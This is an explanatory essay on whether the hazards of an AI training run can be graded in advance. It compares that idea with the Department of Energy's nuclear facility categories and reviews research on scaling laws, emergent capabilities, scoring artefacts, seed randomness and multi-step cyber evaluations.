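# Can the hazards of an AI training run be graded before it starts?

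## Grading a training run before it starts, and the argument against it

Hazard grading means sorting dangerous work into classes before it begins, with each class determining which precautions apply. Biologists grade a planned experiment when they choose a containment level for a pathogen. Nuclear operators grade a building by the radioactive material inside it. Researchers and policymakers now ask whether artificial intelligence developers can do the same for a training run, the process of training a model from the first step to its finished form.

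The hazard of a training run is what the finished model can do. A capable enough model might help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a scheme in which companies would first notify their government of planned frontier runs, meaning runs for the most capable models of the day. Later they would submit a risk assessment before each run, and eventually they might need a regulator's approval, as the organisers of some high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches already do. All of this assumes that somebody can judge beforehand how dangerous a run is. The usual objection is that nobody can, because dangerous capabilities appear unpredictably as models grow.

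### How a training run proceeds

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model receives text from a huge collection and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After trillions of predictions, the weights encode a good deal of grammar, fact and technique that nobody put in by hand.

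Later stages adjust the same weights with different material. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists the stages for Instella-MoE, an openly released model. Its developers pretrained it on 7.1 trillion tokens, continued with mid-training on about 100 billion more, heavy in science and reasoning, and then extended it to longer texts. They followed this with fine-tuning on examples of good answers, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning (RL).

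In RL, the model produces attempts at a task, something scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more probable. For Mellum 2, another 2026 model, the scorer was always a program that could check the answer. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a learned scorer makes its own errors, which could obscure the training signal. The developers ran RL separately on two fine-tuned variants and produced two deployable models, one of them trained on harder problems for extended reasoning. A grade for a project like this has to cover the training of both models.

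Mid-training can determine whether RL works at all, even when it uses relatively little data. Instella-MoE's mid-training came to under 2 per cent of its pretraining tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the OctoThinker study, in which the same RL recipe greatly improved reasoning in Qwen, a model family with reasoning-dense mid-training, but failed entirely on Llama, which lacked it. On this account, the difference depended on whether the base model already showed some self-correction for RL to strengthen, not on its size or architecture.

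Throughout a training run, developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, which can be tested like a finished model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion weights, after training had ended. One set of tests used 25 checkpoints from pretraining, which ended at 3,896 billion tokens, and 12 from mid-training. Other tests started with a checkpoint at 5 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of the way through pretraining. The checkpoints share the same architecture and size, so any difference between them comes from further training.

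Testing takes some skill, because a model may have an ability that shows only with the right prompt, tools or a little extra training. Drawing out such abilities is called elicitation. Testing also takes time, which companies have to schedule. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, lists some of the considerations: which high-risk capabilities are at issue, how much larger the planned model is, and whether the developer could reverse a deployment. It also covers how to identify runs that need fuller evaluation, and leading indicators that might give early warning.

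### What the developer knows beforehand

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a planning phase in which developers allocate resources, decide matters such as the amount of compute, and run preliminary experiments. By the end of this phase, they know the model's design, the intended order of the training stages, and the data in bulk, though nobody reads trillions of tokens. They also know the compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations that training will use, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common approximation is six operations per weight per token, so pretraining OLMo-2's seven billion weights on 3,896 billion tokens took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Anyone with the plan could have calculated this figure before training began.

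Smaller models provide the only direct evidence about behaviour. Developers most readily extrapolate pretraining loss, the average error of a model's text predictions on unseen data. The error for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of ln 8, about 2.08. Its perplexity, the exponential of its loss, would be 8, as if it faced eight equally likely tokens each time.

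A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or sometimes performance on a task, to compute, model size or data. One common form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large the model, since text is partly unpredictable. Developers train a series of small models, estimate the constants from their losses, and read off the loss to expect from a large one. If β were 0.3, for instance, ten times the data would halve the last term. The result is a forecast of average error over a great mass of text. Whether a model with that average error could also plan a cyberattack is a further matter, and it needs a separate argument.

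The part of the plan that is easiest to describe, pretraining, may also be the part that matters least. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), earlier improvements came largely from bigger models, more data and more pretraining compute, but recent ones have come increasingly from techniques applied after pretraining and from extra compute at the time of use. A grade based only on pretraining figures would leave out those later gains.

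### How the Department of Energy grades a nuclear facility

The US Department of Energy (DOE) requires the contractors who run its nuclear facilities to place each one in a hazard category. The DOE's *Hazard Categorization of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2018) sets out the method. For most facilities, the category depends on how much radioactive material the building holds.

| Category | Potential consequences | What puts a facility there |
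|---|---|---|
| 1 | Significant beyond the site | A large reactor (design power of 20 megawatts or more), or official designation |
| 2 | Significant across the site | Enough material to give a 1 rem dose just under 300 metres away, a possible chain reaction, or a smaller reactor |
| 3 | Significant only locally | Enough material to give a 10 rem dose 30 metres away |
| Below 3 | Less than any of these | Smaller amounts |

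A rem is a unit of radiation dose; natural sources give the average American about a third of one each year. The standard's threshold quantities work backwards from the dose. For material that people breathe in, the calculation for category 2 is in outline

dose = M × R × X × B × C

where M is the amount of material, R the fraction that becomes airborne and breathable, X a factor for dilution in the air on the way, B the rate at which a person breathes, and C the dose per unit inhaled. Setting the dose at 1 rem and solving for M gives the threshold. For plutonium-239 the answer is 1,090 grams, provided that a chain reaction is impossible. The category 3 threshold, which uses the closer distance and the most restrictive of five routes of exposure, is 38.2 grams.

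Buildings hold mixtures of substances, so the operator divides the amount of each substance by its threshold and adds up the ratios. Suppose a laboratory holds 20 grams of plutonium-239 and 0.4 grams of caesium-137, whose category 3 threshold is 0.711 grams. Neither substance reaches its threshold, but the ratios are 0.52 and 0.56. Their sum is 1.08, which exceeds 1, so the laboratory falls in category 3.

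The method is cautious in two ways that matter for the comparison with AI. The operator must grade on the maximum inventory if the amount varies. The hazard analysis behind the final category must also assume that preventive and mitigating controls are absent, so good filters cannot lower the grade. The operator may, however, take account of the material's physical form. In the standard's example, the threshold for phosphorus-32 could rise from 12 curies to as much as 600 in a less volatile form. Substances with no calculated threshold are given a default. For an unlisted alpha emitter it is 55 curies, slightly stricter than the 67.6 curies for plutonium-239.

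Chain reactions need separate treatment because the danger does not rise smoothly with mass, and a little more material can make an enormous difference. A facility goes into category 2 if its fissile material exceeds any of a set of mass limits, unless the operator can show that the process or layout rules out a chain reaction. Physicists know roughly where the limits lie, so the abrupt rise in danger does little to make the grade less reliable.

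Under the Department of Energy's *General Statement of Safety Basis Policy*, operators of facilities in categories 1 to 3 must analyse the facility, the work and its hazards, and choose safeguards from that analysis rather than from the category alone. A simple, low-hazard facility may need only a short, qualitative document, while a complex, high-hazard one needs a far more elaborate one. Anyone building a new facility in these categories must get a preliminary analysis approved before buying materials or starting construction, although the department can allow limited work earlier. If an operator has argued a facility down to a lower category and then plans a change, or finds something unexpected in the inventory, the basis for that category needs checking again.

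### What to count in a training run

Compute is the obvious measure for grading a training run. The developer can calculate it before the run starts, it is hard to confuse with anything else, and some laws already use it to decide which models they cover. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* says compute thresholds are easy to measure, relevant to many risks and available long before any risk materialises, but it also calls them an unreliable proxy for risk.

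DOE's nuclear formula has a value for every link between a gram of plutonium and a dose to a person standing nearby. For a training run, the corresponding links would go from compute to loss, from loss to capabilities, and from capabilities to harm in the world. Scaling laws cover the first link, but nothing as settled as a table of radiation doses covers the other two. In the OctoThinker result, two models given the same RL recipe diverged because of what their earlier training data had contained, which suggests how much a grade assigned before the run could miss.

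The hazards also differ in timing. Plutonium is dangerous before anyone starts work on it, whereas an AI model acquires its capabilities during the training run. But DOE already grades some hazards that the work itself will create. It designates its large reactors partly by their design power and their potential inventory of fission products, which will exist only after the reactor has been running. DOE can do this because the relation between a reactor's power and its fission products is well understood. Sceptics deny that the relation between compute and capability is understood this well.

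### Three tasks for a grade

People who argue about grading often want different things from a grade. It might be meant to name the dangerous capability a run will produce, to limit the severity of the harm without specifying how the harm would come about, or only to choose the precautions. Campos and colleagues give an explicitly fictional rule that includes all three. If a model scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a set of computer-security tasks, the developer must maintain a stated level of security to keep the risk of causing economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1 per cent a year. (Their rule refers to damage "below" $500 million, but they evidently mean damage on that scale.) The capability is skill at hacking, the severity is a sum of money with a probability attached, and the precaution is the security level.

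Developers' present methods look weakest at naming the capability. Companies tend to list a few areas in advance, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and test for those. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the companies' published safety plans, gives one plan a score of 0 per cent for identifying unknown risks, because it contains no procedure for finding new kinds of danger before deployment. The score is evidence of what the company has committed to on paper, but it doesn't show whether a better procedure would succeed.

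Bounding severity requires less detail but more knowledge of the world outside the model. A model's ability to write an exploit matters more if defenders are slow to repair their systems, and capability tests don't measure how quickly they do so. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved how far capability assessments can inform risk decisions and how to fit their results into broader risk models. DOE avoids much of this difficulty because it fixes the victim's position, the weather and the breathing rate by convention.

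Choosing precautions may require less information if the same safeguard protects against many dangers, though it is unclear how often that holds. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), developers can feasibly set capability thresholds for current and near-future models, but they will struggle to anticipate which safeguards will suit capabilities far beyond the present frontier. So a grade might be useful for the next run but of little use for one several generations away.

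### The argument in three premises

The case against advance grading combines claims that often appear separately:

1. Precautions must be fixed before the run begins.
2. Fixing them requires knowing which dangerous capabilities the run will produce.
3. Those capabilities cannot be predicted.

Therefore no grade given beforehand can be relied on.

Premises 2 and 3 are enough to imply the conclusion for any grade meant to set precautions. Premise 1 explains why the conclusion matters. If a developer could safely settle the precautions partway through the run, an unreliable early grade would be a nuisance. Otherwise, the developer must either start without a reliable grade or not start. The argument doesn't settle which, so someone who accepts every step could use it to defend ungraded training or to oppose training altogether.

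Evidence on premise 1 concerns how long safeguards take to build and how early harm could begin. Campos and colleagues favour doing most of the risk work before training, because strong containment takes a long time to put in place and commercial pressure grows as a release date approaches. They also note that developers could lose control of a model during training itself. Yet they want developers to keep measuring capabilities throughout the run, update the thresholds if something unexpected turns up, and pause development if the required controls are missing. Whether such pauses work in practice, at points agreed in advance or otherwise, is directly relevant to the premise.

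Premise 2 depends on how specific the precautions are. Campos and colleagues distinguish containment, such as guarding the weights against theft, from deployment measures, such as filters on what users can ask. Guarding the weights helps whether the model turns out to be good at virology or at hacking, but developers can build a filter for questions about pathogens only if they have thought of that danger. Campos and colleagues also describe assurance processes, which would provide positive evidence that a model with dangerous abilities will not cause harm. As of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated one that gave strong guarantees for large language models. Premise 2 becomes weaker as general measures provide more of the necessary protection. Evidence that a worst-case assumption can replace a forecast, as it does in the DOE method, would also weaken it.

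Premise 3 depends on how accurate past predictions have been, especially those made before the forecasters saw the result. A curve fitted to finished models is weaker evidence, because the analyst can choose the curve after seeing the results. It also matters what was predicted. A forecaster might foresee that a model will be better at hacking but not how much better, or might get the final level right but not the point in training at which the ability appeared. For setting precautions, an overestimate does less damage than an underestimate, so a forecast could be much too high and still be useful as an upper limit.

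General claims that AI is unpredictable are common, but they vary in what they support. *Dark Speculation* (2025) makes one of the strongest, that analysts cannot list all the relevant events for frontier AI and that probabilities lose much of their meaning without such a list. But those events are harms in the world, which are harder to list than a model's abilities, and the paper also proposes a way to assess risk under these conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that new capabilities "sometimes emerge unpredictably". This is much weaker than saying that capabilities cannot be predicted, though a single unforeseen capability could invalidate a grade if it were dangerous enough.

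*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adds that people often discover unexpected capabilities only after a system is developed and deployed. Premise 3 needs observations like this, but this one has two possible explanations. Perhaps nobody could have forecast the capabilities from smaller models. Or perhaps they were present in checkpoints that the developer tested, and poor elicitation missed them. In that case, poor elicitation would also undermine any plan to catch dangerous capabilities by testing during the run.

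## What emergence means, and whether it depends on the measure

Premise 3, that nobody can predict dangerous capabilities, usually rests on the idea of emergence. In research on language models, an emergent capability is one that larger models have and smaller ones lack. People often use the word to mean more than this. Some mean that the capability rose sharply as models grew. Others mean that nobody predicted it, or that nobody thought to test for it.

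CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes an older sense of emergence from the study of complex systems, in which the behaviour of a whole is hard to work out from its parts. Every ability of a neural network is emergent in this sense, because developers specify how the network learns but not what it learns. We therefore can't use this sense to tell a hazardous run from a harmless one, and the dispute about grading concerns newer senses of the word.

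### Sharp, unpredicted and untested

A sharp rise can be predictable. Suppose a family of models scores 40 on an exam at 10²² FLOP and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute, and the pass mark is 55. Models below about 3 × 10²³ FLOP fail, and those above it pass. A graph of passes against compute has a vertical step, but anyone who knows the trend and the pass mark can calculate where it will come. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, describes the general case, in which a smoothly growing score is compared with a fixed threshold. The Department of Energy's mass limits for fissile material use the same idea.

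A capability can also take people by surprise without any jump. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of computer-security tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take human experts. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Both estimates describe a steady exponential curve, but the slower one implies growth by a factor of 2.8 in a year and the faster one by a factor of 5.9. A developer who had scheduled precautions around the first estimate would have been late. (Two models that AISI tested afterwards, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, went well above even the faster curve, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend.)

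Some abilities go unnoticed because nobody has looked for them. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) tried using ordinary language models as recommendation systems, which suggest what a customer might like next. To their surprise, the models could do this in a simple way with very little help, and larger models did it better. A forecaster with a few measurements could probably have extended the trend, but researchers had seldom studied large language models in this role. Ganguli and colleagues also asked models to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend. They think nobody should use language models for this, but chose it to show how a harmful ability could develop unnoticed.

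Tests can understate what a model can do when they predate a technique that improves its performance. CSET gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks a model to reason step by step. This can greatly improve a finished model's mathematics with no further training.

A sharp rise in a capability does little harm to a hazard grade if the developer knows at what scale it will come. It is dangerous when the developer doesn't know, because a small model that shows no sign of the capability is poor evidence about a model ten times larger, and a modest forecasting error can cause a large error in the estimated hazard. A capability that nobody predicted undermines any grade that depends on a forecast, whether it rises steeply or gradually. A capability that nobody tests for is a longer-lasting problem, because tests during or after the run will miss it too. Only general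 precautions, such as guarding the weights, would still help.

### The first reports of emergence

Ganguli and colleagues worked at Anthropic, an AI developer, and wrote partly for policymakers. They wanted to draw attention to the odd fact that developers could forecast a large model's average error very well from its size, data and compute, but could not forecast what the model would be able to do. The accurate error forecasts made developers willing to invest in larger models. Both can be true because any single task is a tiny part of everything a model might write, so performance on that task can change quickly while the average error changes smoothly. They compared this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than individual days.

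The best-known example is arithmetic. Every version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with under 6 billion weights added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 per cent of the time. The version with 13 billion weights was right 8 per cent of the time, and the one with 175 billion was right 80 per cent of the time. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with under 6 billion weights scored below 30 per cent, where guessing would score 25. The version with 280 billion scored 60. In a family of Google models that wrote computer programs, the share of programs that solved a given problem improved very little over a hundredfold increase in size, then rose from 6 to 13 per cent between 68 billion and 138 billion weights.

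The Gopher comparison is weak evidence of an abrupt rise, because the larger model has more than 40 times as many weights as the smaller ones, and almost any curve could connect two points that far apart. The programming models differed in size by only a factor of two, so they are better evidence of a steep rise, although 13 per cent is still a low score.

Later that year, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases and gave the definition that most later work has used, that an ability is emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is ...". In the paper's graphs, performance stays close to chance as compute grows, then climbs well above chance beyond some point. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. CSET observes that the definition includes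 neither suddenness nor unpredictability, though Wei and colleagues plainly meant both. The table gives some of the scales at which they saw an ability appear.

| Ability | Model | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 26 topics | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
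| MMLU, 30 topics | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Benefit from chain-of-thought prompting on maths problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

These figures shouldn't be used as a grading table, like the Department of Energy's threshold quantities for plutonium. Chinchilla reached its MMLU result with a quarter of Gopher's weights. Wei and colleagues themselves warn that the scale at which an ability appears isn't fixed, and that better training data could lower it. They report, for instance, that fine-tuning to follow instructions hurt the performance of models trained with 7 × 10²¹ FLOP or less, and helped only at around 10²³ FLOP. Another group soon got the same behaviour from smaller models of a different design.

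Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how experts can misdiagnose a model's failure. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be responsible, and proposed training a model of similar size that could read text in both directions. PaLM later beat chance with the usual one-directional design and about eight times GPT-3's compute. Anyone who had accepted the developers' explanation when grading PaLM would have expected it to fail too.

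Wei and colleagues also noted that gradual improvement could look sudden in their results if a test counted an answer only when the whole string was right. They checked six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that the models' error on the correct answers was already falling at model sizes where the official scores were flat. They did not think this settled the matter, because sudden rises also occurred on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get right, and because they couldn't use the falling error to predict where the official score would start to rise sharply.

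### The argument that scoring creates the jumps

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed this caveat into a rival explanation. They treated sharpness and unpredictability as separate properties and argued that a researcher's choice of measure could produce both.

Their mathematical model begins with a smooth scaling law for the average error on each token, ℓ, which falls as a model gets larger. The probability of getting one token right is then

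p = e^(−ℓ)

If an answer has k tokens, all of which must be right, and the errors are independent, the probability of a fully correct answer is

pᵏ = e^(−kℓ)

Because of the factor k, a small fall in ℓ makes little difference to a one-token answer but a great difference to a long one. The same arithmetic applies to any task in which every step must succeed, such as one with 50 steps.

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps failed, out of 50 | Chance of completing the whole task |
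|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | about 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | about 8% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | about 61% |

A researcher who counts failed steps sees steady improvement, even while the share of tasks completed goes from almost zero to a small fraction and then to more than half. Over that period, accuracy per step has risen by a tenth and the completion rate by a factor of more than 100.

Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that completes 0.5 per cent of such tasks has about a 60 per cent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100, and the researcher may then record the ability as absent. Schaeffer and colleagues add that developers train few very large models, so a graph often has too few points at that scale to show the shape of the rise.

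The researchers first tested this explanation on GPT-3, which anyone could query. Four versions, from 350 million to 175 billion weights, multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. When only a completely correct answer counted, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models grew. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. On this measure, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they returned to the strict measure with many more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

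For BIG-Bench, the researchers relied mainly on published results. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 measures showed any sign of emergence. In a list of emergent abilities hand-labelled by a co-author of the *Emergent Abilities* paper, more than 92 per cent appeared under two measures. One gives credit only if the model puts the highest probability on the right option, and the other only if the output matches the target exactly. Outputs were available for LaMDA, a Google model family, so the researchers rescored some of its emergent tasks with the Brier score, a continuous measure, and the jumps in performance disappeared.

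Finally, they deliberately produced emergence themselves. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. For networks that classified handwritten characters, they produced a similar jump by giving credit only when a network got every character in a sequence right.

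The image experiments establish that scoring can create a jump, and the GPT-3 experiment shows that it did so in the most famous case. The 92 per cent figure is weaker evidence. It is the share of reported jumps that appeared under two strict measures, which isn't the same as the share that vanish when somebody rescores them. It would also mean more if the paper set it beside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those measures. A separate point, about chance, is harder to dismiss. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures and about 10 model families, there are many thousands of combinations in which a researcher could find a jump by luck. (The paper puts the total at about a million, though its own figures multiply to 88,000.)

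Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that language models might still have emergent abilities. They also wrote that their assumption of independent errors was false but gave a useful approximation. CSET reports that the science committee of the US House of Representatives nevertheless described the earlier work as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis".

CSET's own objection is more relevant to grading. The researchers devised their smooth measures after the jumps were known. They could explain the rise in whole-answer accuracy using the per-digit results, but that does not show whether anyone could choose the right measure before seeing a model succeed.

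### Thresholds that remain under continuous measures

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found cases where the flat stretch before a jump remained even under a continuous measure, which suggests that scoring isn't the whole explanation. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and plotted test results against pretraining loss instead of size. The results included checkpoints taken about every 43 billion tokens from three of the models (1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights).

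On each of 12 datasets, models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. Scores on eight datasets, including tests of common sense and reading comprehension, improved from the beginning as loss fell. Scores on the other four stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. The four were MMLU, a comparable Chinese exam, a set of English math word problems, and its Chinese translation.

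For the two exams, the researchers repeated the analysis with continuous measures. The probability that a model gave to the correct option began to rise only once the loss fell below the same threshold. The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used on LaMDA, adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. This score, however, improved somewhat before the loss reached the threshold.

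Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement was not learning. On a four-option exam whose correct answers are spread evenly, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives every option a probability of a quarter scores 0.75, half as much, though neither model uses any information about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 is evidence of knowledge, and the models scored below that only after the loss had passed the threshold. On their reading of the LaMDA graphs, only the largest model beat guessing on those tasks, which means much of the smooth improvement came from models moving towards even guesses.

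This reply is strong for multiple-choice exams but weaker against the arithmetic results, because a correct digit is a real part of a correct answer, though perhaps not always a useful one (5,402 and 9,402 share three of their four digits but differ by 4,000). Du and colleagues also applied the continuous measures only to the two exams, so their evidence for a threshold on the word problems still comes from scoring final answers as right or wrong.

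Du and colleagues found that scores began to rise at a threshold loss of 2.2, but the rise was gradual, so a developer who tested checkpoints would have seen the ability while it was still weak. The ability would have been harder to predict before the run. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, with between 300 million and 6 billion weights, on at most 500 billion tokens each, and all of them stayed close to chance on the four difficult tests. Somebody with only those 28 models would have had flat lines to extrapolate, and could not have told from them that larger runs would rise above chance.

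With a known threshold, the position is much better. If the amount of data is fixed, a scaling law gives the size at which a model will reach a threshold loss η:

N = N₀ × (η − E)^(−1/α)

Here E is again the floor on the loss, and the developer estimates N₀ and α from smaller models. The required size is sensitive to the threshold η. If E were 1.7 and α were 0.3, lowering η from 2.2 to 2.1 would roughly double it. A developer also can't use Du and colleagues' figure of 2.2, because loss depends on the training text and on how the software divides it into tokens. And fine-tuning on instructions after pretraining can improve results on MMLU and the word problems, as Du and colleagues acknowledge.

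### Luck in the training run

Part of what looks like an effect of size may be luck. A network starts training with random weights and sees its data in a random order, and the developer fixes both with a number called a seed. Large runs are so expensive that researchers usually plot only one model at each size, which hides the variation between seeds. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports on hundreds of small models trained at each size with different seeds to reveal that variation.

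In one experiment, researchers trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes the results fell into two clusters, because some models had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and others failed. As the models grew, the proportion that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A graph with one model at each size could therefore show a jump or a nearly straight line, depending on which cluster each model happened to fall into. On a similar counting task, the researchers found random seeds that produced each kind of graph.

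To check whether strict scoring had created the two clusters, they replaced whole-answer accuracy with the largest error on any token in the answer, which changes continuously as the model's predictions change. The clusters remained.

A second experiment used Qwen2.5, a family of real language models. The researchers reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a model with half a billion weights, then continued its training on news text mixed with MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. With 5 per cent MMLU questions, most of the models scored close to zero. With 10 per cent, they split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other 25 per cent or above. With more than 20 per cent, all 80 scored around or above the level of guessing. A model with 1.5 billion weights reached the level of guessing every time on the 10 per cent mixture. Across runs, the smaller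 model's loss on MMLU questions also formed separate clusters, while its ordinary training loss had a smooth distribution with a single peak.

The models near zero had failed to produce a valid multiple-choice answer. Du and colleagues' models may also have known more than they could express in the exam's format, which raises a doubt about their threshold. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to difficulty, since MMLU demands more knowledge than the tests that improved from the start. If format also contributed, better elicitation might have shown some ability at higher losses.

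Zhao and colleagues still found that scale mattered in the addition task. No model with fewer than three layers learned the general method, and at three layers some highly successful runs suddenly appeared. The threshold was real, but it lay well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

This could help a grader who can afford repeated small runs. If 5 per cent of runs at some size acquire an ability, training twenty models instead of one raises the chance of seeing it at least once from 5 to 64 per cent. A rare success at small scale would be a warning about larger models. The developer would still train the full-size model only once, so the grade would have to be a probability. It is uncertain how far the pattern extends to the largest models, because the experiments used toy models and small ones that the researchers had partly reset.

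Chance also affects when a model learns an ability during a run. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined Pythia, a set of openly released models with many saved checkpoints. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random seeds for each. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten models learned it, at varying points in training but earlier on average than the smaller models.

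The researchers tracked the probability that a model gave the correct next token. It stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next, an interval of 1,000 steps in a run of 143,000. Probability is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump. They also found a likely cause in the network's attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. When they copied a few of these patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, the earlier model recovered most of the missing performance.

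The researchers chose single questions because the ability to answer even similar ones emerged at slightly different times. Averaging over many questions would smooth out the sudden improvements. A broad skill such as programming might therefore improve smoothly while its component skills appear suddenly and in an unpredictable order, which would fit Ganguli and colleagues' comparison with the weather.

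These results rule out the strongest version of the scoring argument. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review published in November 2026, similarly concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported cases, but that researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. It remains unclear which changes in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* suggests that a claim of emergence is more convincing if it holds up when researchers change the measure and the prompt, separate easy questions from hard ones, and look for the mechanism. Baherwani and colleagues were able to do much of this for the task of repeating a sequence of numbers, but it would be far harder for an ability like planning a cyberattack.

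### Whether harm is all-or-nothing

Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous measures for forecasting, but a strict measure may be closer to what a grader cares about. As CSET points out, a model that can almost do a task is often not much more useful than one that can't do it at all. An intruder who completes 49 of the 50 steps needed to copy a database has not copied it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability that appears suddenly under a strict measure but gradually under a finer one should still count as emergent. For setting precautions, whether the ability is called emergent matters less than which measure tracks the harm.

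The Last Ones, a test from AISI, illustrates the difference. It simulates an attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The attacker must find weaknesses, steal credentials, move between machines and finally extract data from a protected database. The test has a single final objective, but evaluators also record partial progress by grouping the steps into nine milestones, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes. In results AISI published in 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

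If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, the 60 and 30 per cent completion rates would correspond to accuracies of about 98.4 and 96.3 per cent per step. The completion rates are rough because each comes from only ten attempts, but they suggest that a forecast of per-step accuracy would need to be precise enough to detect a difference of about two percentage points.

Real steps vary in difficulty. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, an openly released model, kept pace with the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from this whether a model that stalls lacks a particular hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

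One difficult step can make an average very misleading. Suppose a model has 99.9 per cent accuracy on 49 steps of a 50-step attack and 5 per cent on the other. Its average accuracy is 98 per cent, which in the simple formula would give a 36 per cent chance of finishing, but the true chance is about 5 per cent. If the next model performs the difficult step as well as the others, the chance of finishing rises to 95 per cent, although average accuracy has risen by less than two points. Changing the scoring would not remove this jump, because the model really has become able to finish the attack. Somebody who had tested the difficult step separately might have predicted it.

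The number of steps matters as much as the accuracy on each one. To finish a task half the time, a model needs about 93 per cent accuracy per step if the task has 10 steps, 98.6 per cent if it has 50 and 99.7 per cent if it has 200. If a grader thinks an attack has 50 steps when it has 100, they will expect a model with 99 per cent accuracy per step to succeed 61 per cent of the time instead of 37. The grade would then be too high, which is the safer mistake. It would be too low if the attack had fewer steps than the grader thought, perhaps because somebody found a shortcut.

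A model's chance of finishing a task also depends on whether it can retry failed steps. Suppose it has 90 per cent accuracy on each of 50 steps. If it can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, its effective accuracy per step becomes 99 per cent, and its chance of finishing rises from 0.5 per cent to 61 per cent with no improvement in the model. Whether it gets a second try depends on the target. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, whereas a well-defended company might shut an intruder out after one mistake.

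An attacker may also be able to repeat the whole attempt. At a 0.5 per cent success rate, 100 independent attempts give about a 40 per cent chance of at least one success. So a completion rate that looks like zero on a small test could already be dangerous if attempts take little money or effort and failures have no consequences.

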